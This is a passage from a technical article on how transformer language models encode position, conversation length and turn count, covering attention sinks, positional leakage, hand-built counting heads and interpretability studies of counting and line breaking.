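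The construction needs a first token that differs from the rest. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *StableMask*, point out what happens when every token is the same. All the value vectors equal some vector *v*, the attention weights sum to 1, and the output is *v* at every position:

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v = v$$

In tests, models with only relative encodings did badly on tasks that combined identical inputs with questions about absolute position. Real conversations are less uniform, but in a model without BOS, the first token may be a turn delimiter that appears again at every turn. The head's output would then mix turn number with position.

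### Variance and similarity

Position also shows up without a special first token or any training. An average of many random vectors varies less than an average of a few. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out the size of the effect in an untrained NoPE model, where attention is almost uniform. Each coordinate of the attention output at the *t*-th token has variance

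$$\frac{D^2\sigma^4}{t}$$

where *D* is again the width of the residual stream and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. They fed random vectors into frozen, untrained models and trained a probe to predict position among 512 tokens. It did better as the number of layers increased. After training on ordinary text, the lowest layer still followed the formula closely, while higher layers departed from it.

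This signal also weakens at later positions. The variance halves between the 10th and 20th tokens but falls by only 0.6% between the 1,760th and 1,770th. Chi and colleagues suggest this is why Haviv's probe got worse later in the text.

A linear probe can also miss position information carried only by variance. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, showed that if attention is exactly uniform, the average output over many texts is the same at every position. Only the spread around that average changes. In practice, trained heads attend to some tokens more than others. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens have more tokens to attend to, so the average output shifts quickly over the first few positions and then levels off.

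Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, offer a rival account based on the similarity between tokens. The 50th and 51st tokens average over almost the same vectors, so their outputs point in almost the same direction. In the simplest case, with uniform attention and value vectors at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the outputs at the *s*-th token and a later *t*-th token is

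$$\cos(o_s, o_t) = \sqrt{s/t}$$

This is 0.99 for the 50th and 51st tokens and 0.71 for the 50th and 100th.

Zuo and colleagues trained six-layer models on four tasks, including adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. For pairs of earlier tokens, they measured how often the one nearer to a given token was also more similar to it. The input embeddings gave roughly chance, which is about 50%. After one layer, the figure was 80 to 95% in trained models and 97 to 99% in untrained ones. Variance was less reliable in trained models. By the last layer, it ordered tokens correctly 43 to 85% of the time, compared with 76 to 85% for similarity.

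They also trained probes on variance, on similarity and on the full vectors, and similarity gave the best results in almost every layer. However, the feature was each token's similarity to the *last* token. The causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to the last one, so the model could not use this feature to compute position at those tokens. At the last token, it could use the feature to estimate how far back the others are, but that is relative position. The inputs were also very short, at 32 tokens. I see the two accounts as compatible, since both effects follow from averaging over a growing prefix. Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither is likely to explain the models' perfect scores.

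### The first token as a reference point

Trained models often make the first token distinctive even when it isn't a BOS token. It usually becomes an attention sink, receiving a large share of attention whatever its content. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something, and attending to a token that carries little meaning is harmless.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, a different group from the one behind YaRN, explain how this happens. Position 0 attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every other output is an average, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. If the value vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c$ to each other, the expected squared length of the output is

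$$c + (1-c)\sum_j a_{t,j}^2$$

The sum of the squared attention weights is 1 at position 0 and 1/*t* when attention is uniform over *t* tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the first layer's output had an average length of 0.87 at position 0, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. Within two layers, the feedforward sublayers turn this small difference into a very long vector at position 0 that points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.

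Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads that give position 0 more than 30% of their attention. Removing BOS lowered this share from 90% to 79% in Llama-3.2-1B, with little change from the third layer on, and from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B. They attribute Mistral's drop to its training with sliding-window attention, which often left the first token outside the window and led the model to rely on the BOS embedding.

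Ruscio and colleagues argue that the sink is tied to the token, not the position. When they moved BOS to position 8, the sink moved with it in both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. When they put a random uncommon token at position 0 in Llama, no head gave that token more than 5% of its attention on average, which is hard to reconcile with Peng's result for the same model. But their results also suggest that position matters. After BOS moved to position 8 in Llama, the strongest head still gave position 0 59% of its attention, and Qwen-2.5-3B had a sink at position 0 even though it has no BOS. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also suggests that both token and position matter. A fixed token inserted at position 2 during training became the sink, but when it was inserted at position 16, the first token became the sink instead.

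The sink cannot store a turn number or a conversation length, because position 0 cannot attend to later tokens. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that when BOS is at position 0, the activations there were identical across eight prompts at every layer they checked in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral. In Qwen, the activations vary with the first token, whose identity explained 91% of the variance in the main component of one head's output.

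However, the amount of attention that the sink receives can depend on length. Suppose its score is Δ points higher than every other token's. Its weight is then

$$a_{t,0} = \frac{e^\Delta}{e^\Delta + t - 1}$$

With Δ = 0, this is the 1/*t* construction. With Δ = 7, the sink gets 92% of the attention at the 100th token, 52% at the 1,000th and 35% at the 2,000th. In a long conversation, this decline would be a much clearer signal than 1/*t*. Yin and colleagues observed a decline of this kind in the excess attention to tokens such as the first one, which was strongest at the start of a text and weakened as attention was divided among more tokens. Later layers could use this decline to estimate length, but the observation doesn't show that they do.

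RoPE can also help models recover absolute position, because a token's distance from position 0 is its absolute position. A head that recognises the first token can therefore give it a score that depends on the current token's absolute position. Rounding errors also make scores depend on absolute position, though the effect is smaller. In theory, adding the same number to every position leaves RoPE's attention scores unchanged, but *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that this is not quite true in bfloat16. The discrepancy came mainly from the first token and grew with the length of the text.

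### Position signals in larger models

Dong and colleagues looked for positional information in models with contexts of 2,048 tokens or more. They ran 32,000 texts through each model and averaged the activations at each position, so that differences in content largely cancelled out. They then subtracted the average over all positions, which left a vector specific to each position. They did this for several standard models and for versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further with RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding.

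After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer of TinyLlama, the vectors were spread out across all 2,048 positions. To find where this positional information came from, Dong and colleagues took the values that attention copies and removed the positional vectors of either the first few tokens or a later group. They then compared the later tokens' positional vectors with the originals.

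| Model | Similarity, first tokens altered | Similarity, later group altered | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: first tokens altered | Perplexity: later group altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, NoPE | −0.18 | 0.90 | 7.6 | over 1,000 | 10.2 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 0.17 | 0.99 | 6.1 | over 1,000 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | 1.00 | 6.7 | over 1,000 | 6.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 217 | 8.0 |

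Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens anchor the positions of all the others. The results fit that account, but a perplexity above 1,000 means the model has stopped working, and many other features of its activations probably changed too. The first token is also the attention sink, so heads that normally copy almost nothing from it would copy an ordinary vector instead, which could do a lot of damage by itself.

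*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives another reason for the first tokens' influence. Their information reaches later tokens both directly and through the tokens in between, so the mask increases their influence with each layer. This counteracts the decay with distance that RoPE can produce within a layer.

Sliding-window attention slows this process. In a version of TinyLlama with 512-token windows, each additional layer gave distinct vectors to about 512 more positions. At that rate, a signal from the first token would take four layers to reach the end of either 2,000-token example conversation.

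Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, found that single coordinates of the residual stream track position. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000 and looked for coordinates that rose or fell steadily with position. Every causal model they examined had some. Two interventions showed that such a coordinate depends mainly on the causal mask. Subtracting 200 from the position numbers that RoPE used for tokens 400 to 600 had little effect on it, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 disturbed it a lot.

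Yu and colleagues also provide causal evidence that positional coordinate 213 affects attention in Mistral-7B. They gave the model a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. When they subtracted 0.3 from the coordinate at the tokens of one pair, in layers 15 to 20, attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair, whether or not it contained the requested value. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the coordinate to judge how long the text is. In a single text, the coordinate is also much noisier than the average over 2,000 strings.

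### Leakage in the attention scores of RoPE models

Ruscio and colleagues asked whether absolute position affects attention scores in RoPE models, where by design only distance should matter. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and predicted the score $s_{t,j}$ in two ways. The first prediction used only distance, with a separately fitted value $f(t-j)$ for every possible distance. The second also used the two positions themselves. The improvement is their measure of leakage:

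$$\Delta R^2 = R^2\big[f(t-j) + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 j\big] - R^2\big[f(t-j)\big]$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that a prediction explains. The texts were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

Average leakage was small, between 1.4% and 1.8% of the variance, but it reached 24% in one Mistral head. Random tokens produced about as much leakage as natural text in Llama-3.2-1B, so the content of the passages did not cause it. Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask from the trained models, letting every token attend to the whole passage.

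| Model | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Share remaining | Share remaining, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% | 66% |

They attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator, the sum that makes attention weights add up to 1. The causal mask gives this sum more terms at later positions. They attribute the part that remained to positional information in the residual stream.

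This division doesn't follow from the measurements. Leakage is defined on the scores before the softmax, so the denominator cannot affect the scores in its own layer. It can only change what the layer writes to the residual stream, which then affects scores in later layers. Both supposed components therefore have to pass through the residual stream.

The first layer's attention scores come directly from the token embeddings, before the mask has any effect, so removing the mask should leave that layer's leakage unchanged. Yet the paper reports that only about half of the leakage remained in Mistral's first layer. Either the layer numbering or the measured quantity must therefore differ from the definition.

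The two sets of shares in the table are also inconsistent. In Llama, between 50% and 70% of the leakage remained in every layer. Since each layer has the same number of heads, the share for the whole model should be in that range too, but the paper gives 35%. The figures for Qwen and Mistral have the same problem.

Ruscio and colleagues also assume that the two components add up to the total. In Llama, however, removing the mask raised leakage at positions 5 to 11 from 0.080 to 0.090, which would make the mask's contribution negative. Removing the mask also puts the models in a situation they weren't trained for. The experiment supports the conclusion that average leakage depends substantially on the mask, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

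Next, they replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. Leakage at the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. They attribute this to the fixed activations at position 0, which later tokens can use as a reference. But they ran this test without the mask, so position 0 could attend to the whole passage and its activations were no longer fixed. A simpler explanation is that a recognisable BOS token lets heads use RoPE to measure distance from the start. Replacing the activations at position 0 in every layer with an average from the middle of the passage increased leakage by 28%.

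Attempts to trace the signal to a single direction or a particular set of heads failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicted position lowered leakage by 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attended most to the sink lowered it by 8%, while disabling 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. This suggests that the signal is spread over many heads and directions. The finding is consistent with Yu's result, since changing one coordinate can redirect attention even if other coordinates carry the same information.

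### After the first few hundred tokens

Leakage was highest at the first five positions, at 0.25 to 0.31. It fell to about a quarter of that over the next seven positions and was 0.003 by positions 200 to 255. In a chat, the first 25 tokens often contain only delimiters and part of the system prompt. In both example conversations, they fall within the first turn.

Ruscio and colleagues also tested texts of up to 768 tokens. In the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, average leakage was flat up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of length. If that trend continued, leakage in a 2,000-token conversation would be about a third of its value at 256 tokens. Absolute position would then have little *average* effect on attention scores in a conversation of several thousand tokens.

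That would still allow a useful estimate of length. An average over hundreds of heads can hide a few that respond strongly to position. The measure also captures only linear effects on scores, while a model could hold position in its residual stream without it affecting most attention. Dong and colleagues found distinct positional vectors at 2,048 tokens, well beyond the length of the texts in the leakage experiments.

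The decline also depends on how a head attends. If its scores keep falling with distance, distant tokens add almost nothing to the softmax denominator, which soon stops changing. If the head attends uniformly to all tokens, the denominator grows with every token. Uniform attention mainly reveals proportional changes in length, so growth from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens can be as noticeable as growth from 10 to 20. A model could therefore plausibly distinguish a short conversation from a long one without being able to distinguish the 1,770th token from the 1,771st. To count turns the same way, a head would have to attend uniformly to the turn delimiters and ignore the text between them.

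## How attention could count turns

One attention head can count turn delimiters if the sequence contains a BOS token to compare them with. The construction below uses hand-chosen weights, so it shows what a transformer could do and is not a finding about any trained model.

Suppose that BOS comes first and that each turn opens with one turn-start token. The head needs two coordinates of the residual stream, and the token embeddings can supply both. One coordinate is 1 at BOS and at every turn-start token and 0 elsewhere. The key copies this coordinate and the query is the same everywhere, so BOS and the turn-start tokens all get a score of Δ while ordinary tokens get 0. The other coordinate is 1 only at BOS, and the value copies it. If Δ is large enough for the head to ignore ordinary tokens, then in turn *k* the head divides its attention equally among *k* + 1 tokens, and only BOS contributes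 to the output:

$$o = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The new head outputs 1/5, or 0.2, at the end of the 4-turn conversation and 1/41, or about 0.024, at the end of the 40-turn conversation. The 1/*t* construction, which attends to every token equally, gives about 0.0005 in both. The new head's output stays constant within a turn and drops when the next one begins. The feedforward sublayer then has to convert 1/(*k* + 1) into *k*. If the template marked only user messages, the same head would count rounds.

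In a RoPE model, the head would need to recognise delimiters using the slowly rotating dimension pairs, because an attention score that changes with distance gives the turns unequal weight. A turn-start token whose score is 0.7 too low counts as about half a turn.

### Precision and dilution

The outputs for neighbouring turn numbers get closer together as a conversation goes on. Going from turn *k* to turn *k* + 1 lowers the output by a fraction 1/(*k* + 2), which is 17% between turns 4 and 5 but only 2.4% between turns 40 and 41. A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. If rounding the output is the only error, the first turn numbers to share a value are 189 and 190. Around turn 1,000, seven or eight consecutive turn numbers share each value. Anything else written to the same coordinate would make turn numbers indistinguishable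 sooner, while spreading the count over several coordinates could delay this.

Ordinary tokens cause a different error. Softmax gives every token some weight, so with *n* ordinary tokens the exact output is

$$o = \frac{e^\Delta}{(k+1)\,e^\Delta + n} = \frac{1}{k + 1 + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

A feedforward sublayer that expects 1/(*k* + 1) would therefore report $k + ne^{-\Delta}$ turns.

| Score advantage Δ | 4 turns, 1,996 ordinary tokens | 40 turns, 1,960 ordinary tokens | 40 turns, 10,000 ordinary tokens |
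|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,040 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 53.2 | 107.4 |
| 9.2 | 4.2 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 40.1 |

When delimiters have no score advantage over ordinary tokens (Δ = 0), the head measures conversation length. When Δ is large, it measures turn number, and at intermediate values it measures a mix of the two. With 10,000 ordinary tokens, Δ must be 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) for one delimiter to have as much weight as all of them combined. That gap is large but not implausible, since an attention sink needs a score advantage of 11.4 to receive 90% of a head's attention when there are 10,000 other tokens.

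The required gap keeps growing with the text, but a trained model's weights are fixed. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this limit. With a finite vocabulary, the weight a global attention head gives any single token must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. In the paper's experiment, a head trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly as the sets grew.

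Dilution is less of a problem when all turns have the same length, because the feedforward sublayer could learn to correct for it. At Δ = 5, each 50-token turn adds 1.33 to the count instead of 1, so the count is always a third too high. But each 500-token turn adds 4.36, and no single correction works for both lengths. A head that counted well when turns were short would therefore overcount after someone pasted in a long document.

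### Counting heads in theory and in small models

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical construction, CountAttend, that uses a very similar head to count copies of the last token in a sequence. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of *c* copies gets a weight of 1/*c*. A positional marker on the last token lets the head output that weight, and the feedforward sublayer inverts it to recover *c*. At a turn-start token, this would give the turn number directly.

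CountAttend also needs a score gap that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Yehudai and colleagues argue that the feedforward sublayer must widen in proportion to the largest count, because a ReLU network can only approximate the curve 1/*x* with straight segments. This seems to overestimate the width needed to count turns. By the standard error formula for linear interpolation, about $\sqrt{2n}$ segments are enough to stay within half a count of the curve for all counts up to *n*, or about 20 segments for 200 turns. The width would need to grow linearly only for much finer accuracy.

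The curve's steepness is a more serious problem, because at turn 40 an error of 0.0003 in the head's output changes the estimated turn number by half a turn.

Yehudai and colleagues also describe a histogram method, in which a head attends to all tokens equally and each type of token has its own direction in the residual stream. Counting every type this way takes at least as many dimensions as there are types, and chat models have far fewer dimensions than token types. Counting turns requires reserving only one direction, for the turn-start token. But because attention averages, the head outputs a proportion, which is 4 in 2,001 or 40 in 2,001 for the example conversations with BOS added. The model would have to multiply this proportion by the conversation's length in tokens to get the turn number.

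Small trained transformers learn to use BOS for counting. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurred in a sequence of ten tokens. They proved that a single feedforward unit is enough if the model has BOS and enough dimensions to keep the token types separate. One trained model with two feedforward units was 99.9% accurate. Its attention weight on BOS varied with the count, and directly changing the contribution of BOS changed the predicted count.

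The learned solution differs from the construction above in that the trained model gave less attention to copies of the current token than to different tokens. More copies therefore presumably left more attention for BOS. This works only if every sequence has the same length. In a conversation, the number of other tokens keeps changing, and the BOS weight would mostly depend on that number.

Generalising to longer sequences is also hard for small models. When Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count tokens in sequences of 50, errors rose sharply once test sequences exceeded that length. A turn counter learned from short conversations could fail the same way, even if better weights exist.

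### Passing a count along or writing it down

Passing a count from one delimiter to the next takes one layer per turn if each turn only adds one. Combining the totals for blocks of turns takes fewer layers. In the first layer, each turn-start token adds its own 1 to that of the turn before, giving a total for two turns. In the next layer it adds the total from two turns back, then from four turns back, and so on. Six layers cover 64 turns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that trained models use this kind of doubling on a harder problem. They trained language models to follow a set of objects through a sequence of rearrangements. They then changed the first step of a sequence and restored the original activations over longer and longer parts of it. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected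 from doubling. They found no evidence that models worked through the sequence one step per layer.

The models had to combine rearrangements in stages because their order matters. Turn counting doesn't depend on order, so one head can add up all the turns in a single layer. Doubling would also be awkward in a chat, because a head would have to find the delimiter exactly 16 turns back, but ordinary positional encodings measure distance in tokens.

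The other option is to write the number in the conversation. Suppose the assistant ends its first reply with "Turn 2" and labels every later reply with its turn number. To label a new reply, the model finds the last number in the transcript and adds two, for the user's message and its own. If the user's messages are also numbered, it adds one. Either way, the model needs the same number of layers at turn 40 as at turn 4, because the previous number is an ordinary input token.

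Only the written number behaves like an explicit step counter. If someone deletes the first 30 of 40 turns, the next written number is still 41. A counting head gives 11, and so does a count passed between delimiters, because the network recomputes both from the shortened transcript. Changing a written number also shifts all the later ones, so the model's own mistakes persist, whereas a head that recounts every time can recover from a single wrong answer.

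### Counting without written reasoning

The closest experiment to counting turns comes from Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered up to 20 short records through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 sets of models how many there were. When the models had to answer immediately, median accuracy on the shortest texts was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20.

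Shan and colleagues found that some heads at the answer position in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B spread their attention over many records, with an effective coverage of about 80%. Switching off the main ones changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count and Gemma's by 24.7%. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed the answers by only 4.0% and 6.0%.

These heads attend to the counted items much as the delimiter head would, but they probably copy different information. By the end of each record, the activations already contained a rough running count. A linear probe explained 91% of the variance in the count in Qwen and 83% in Gemma. But the activations for neighbouring counts overlapped, and a classifier chose the exact count only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. Steering along the count direction at the last record did not reliably change the models'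 answers, so the probe result doesn't establish that the models use that direction.

Sometimes a model answers wrongly even though its activations contain the right count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models on lists of 3 to 15 items. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe failed on list lengths outside its training range, which suggests it had not found a general number scale. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when models counted letters in words. Early and middle layers encoded the count, but parts of the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

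The errors on lists look more systematic than a steady loss of precision would produce. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every 10-item list but on only 5% of 11-item lists, and it strongly favoured the answer 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. Accuracy rose by 7 to 24 percentage points when random strings replaced common words, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens per item, perhaps because they were easier to tell apart. This is mildly encouraging for counting long turns, though a turn can be hundreds of times longer than a word.

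Larger models can count higher. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on strings such as "a, a, a", adding one item at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact answer. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of string lengths about a tenth of the model's capacity.

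These results make it unlikely that all models count with one layer per item. GPT-5.4 reached 212 items with reasoning off and its reply limited to 128 tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish its number of layers, but 212 is more than twice the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity of 320 with reasoning off is less informative, because it often wrote out its counting in the reply. When Dai and Fan limited its replies to 128 tokens, it failed as soon as it started writing out the count, at between 39 and 65 items.

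Dai and Fan also tested whether six open-weight models carry a running count from earlier items to later ones. They took two strings of different lengths and replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items in one with those from the other, from an early layer upwards. Then they let the model read more items. The answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Transplanting activations from a string of the same length changed nothing.

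A head that recounted every item from scratch would not respond this way. The models seem to keep a running total in the activations of recent items and add new items to it. If they did the same at turn delimiters, that would be the intermediate case between recounting and an explicit step counter. However, Dai and Fan studied runs of identical letters, where a total over the whole text also measures its length.

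Another test mixed the counted item with distractors, so that the count differed from the total length. Probes could read the two separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. A model can therefore represent how many items of one kind a text contains separately from how long the text is, which is the distinction between turn number and conversation length. But the models' immediate answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts they handled easily when all the items were identical.

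### Counting in writing

Writing out steps lets a model save intermediate results, but the benefit depends on what the model is counting. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, asked models to count the items in lists that repeated a word such as "apple". In some tests, they divided the list with vertical bars into groups of 6 to 9 items and told the model to write a subtotal for each group before adding the subtotals.

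| Model and method | 11–20 items | 21–30 items | 31–40 items | 41–50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain list, answer only | 80% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain list, step by step | 29% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, divided list, subtotals | 84% | 54% | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain list, answer only | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain list, step by step | 45% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
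| Qwen2.5 7B, divided list, subtotals | 95% | 61% | 38% | 24% |

When a model answers immediately, its counting accuracy drops sharply beyond about 30 items. Asking it to count step by step doesn't prevent this on an undivided list, and dividing the list without asking for subtotals didn't help either. Dividing the list and asking for subtotals works much better, though Hasani and colleagues overstate its accuracy when they call it high across the whole range. Stronger models stayed more accurate. On lists of 91 to 100 items, in groups of 15 to 25, the combined method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24% to 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 20% to 91%.

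Interventions on Qwen2.5 7B showed that it used the subtotals it had written. The model's internal count reset to zero at each vertical bar, and the last item and comma of each group held that group's count. When Hasani and colleagues zeroed the activations of those two tokens, the model became much less likely to write the right subtotal. They also swapped the middle-layer activations of one written subtotal between two problems. In their example, the subtotals are 7, 4 and 8 in one problem and 5, 6 and 3 in the other. Swapping the middle subtotals should change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, and the models' answers generally shifted this way.

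Shan and colleagues also found that reasoning helped models count the scattered records, with average gains of 28 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. The reasoning models listed the records one by one, and before they wrote each item, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the text. Without reasoning, the same models attended to many records at once. In a matched comparison on Qwen3-8B, a classifier identified the running count from the activations at listed items 98% of the time, compared with 46% at the original records without reasoning.

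Shan and colleagues argue that listing the items updates an internal counter even when the items aren't numbered. But a counter carried in the activations would still use up a layer at each item, so an unnumbered list mainly gives the model a shorter, cleaner text to count again.

Dai and Fan, by contrast, tested 77 models with reasoning both on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The table shows some of the more recent models. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so only large changes are meaningful.

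| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 36 | 121, with a larger token limit |

Two other strong models have results for only one setting: 317 for Claude Fable 5 and 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before answering.

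The different tasks can explain the conflict with Shan's results. Dai and Fan's items are identical, so a model that writes "37" has no way to mark which letter was the 37th and can easily lose its place. Of 697 reasoning traces with wrong answers, 434 showed no calculation leading to the answer. In others, the model copied out the letters and counted its own copy, which often ended at a round number or ran far past the end of the original.

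Turns are more like Shan's records. They have delimiters, and each usually contains different text, so a model can list them by content ("asked about trains", "suggested a route") and number the list. Every step still has to succeed. If each one fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct count after *N* steps is

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

If a model has an independent 1% chance of missing each turn, its chance of counting all n turns correctly is 0.99^n, which is 96% for 4 turns and 67% for 40. Shan and colleagues use this formula to explain why even reasoning models got worse when a long text contained many records.

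If the model numbers the turns only when someone asks, it is recounting them in writing, and its list would be shorter if early messages had been deleted. If it keeps the number in the transcript from the start, it only has to make one small update each turn. Another of Dai and Fan's tests suggests that current models can do this reliably. They gave models a starting number and a list of additions and subtractions to apply in order. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical letters, kept track of the total through lists of up to 320 changes, the longest they tried, with accuracy that rounded to 100%.

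## Length counters found inside trained models

Models rarely have to count turns unless someone asks, but they do have to count to predict some kinds of ordinary text. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a line ends when the next word no longer fits, so a model has to track how full the line is. Researchers at Anthropic traced this count through one of the company's chat models, from the input tokens to the prediction. Later work found related mechanisms that track how much of a sentence, a string or a reply is left.

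### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrapped ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a chosen width, between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The model has to decide when to break a line without seeing characters, because its input is a list of tokens. In one example, the line width is about 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 characters just before the name of a chemical element. "Tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. The right choice depends on the length of the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

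The count starts with the token embeddings, which encode how many characters each token has. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate how far the current token is from the last newline. For the first *s* tokens of a line, a head attends only to that newline. After that, it spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens, so the newline's share falls, eventually to zero. The share therefore indicates how many tokens the line has so far.

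The head converts tokens to characters at about 4 characters per token. Its estimate is about 4*s* characters while all its attention is on the newline, and about 4(*s* + *r*) once none is. For one head, *s* is about 4 and *r* is up to 8, so its estimate ranges from about 16 to 48 characters. It also corrects the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Other heads cover other ranges. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the second layer repeat the calculation using the first layer's estimates, and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

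The newline serves the same purpose here as BOS does in the 1/*t* construction and in the head that counts turn delimiters. But each newline also restarts the count, which BOS cannot do because it occurs only once.

### A count on a curve

The model represents the count as a position along a curve, not as one number that gets larger. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a curve that twists through several dimensions, six of which capture 95% of the variance. They call the curve a manifold. It is one-dimensional because moving along it changes only the count, but it needs the extra dimensions to bend.

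Ten features from a crosscoder mark stretches of the curve. A crosscoder is a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One of the ten is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The stretches get longer as the count rises, so the model represents high counts less precisely than low ones.

A curve stores the count better than a straight line would, because neighbouring counts can stay apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. On a line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep 150 values distinguishable, and the normalisation that transformers apply before each layer would squeeze them together again. A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts, because a linear map can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift a line.

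Even so, an ordinary linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear probe for turn number could likewise succeed even if the model did not store the number along a single direction. Precision is also limited, since the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to choose among the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token holds the length of the line it ended, on a similar curve. Attention heads in later layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare that length with the current count to detect the end of the current line.

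In a simplified version with a single circle, the current count *i* and the line width *k* are arrows at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$. The head's query and key matrices rotate one arrow relative to the other by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$. Its attention score for the newline is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This peaks when *ε* characters remain, whatever the line width. RoPE turns two positions into a distance in the same way, but here the positions are measured in characters and earlier layers compute the angles.

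The rotation is visible in the real model. In the residual stream, the directions that probes use for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, which is highest when the two numbers are equal. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head's matrices transform these directions, the similarity rises to nearly 1 and each count matches a slightly larger width.

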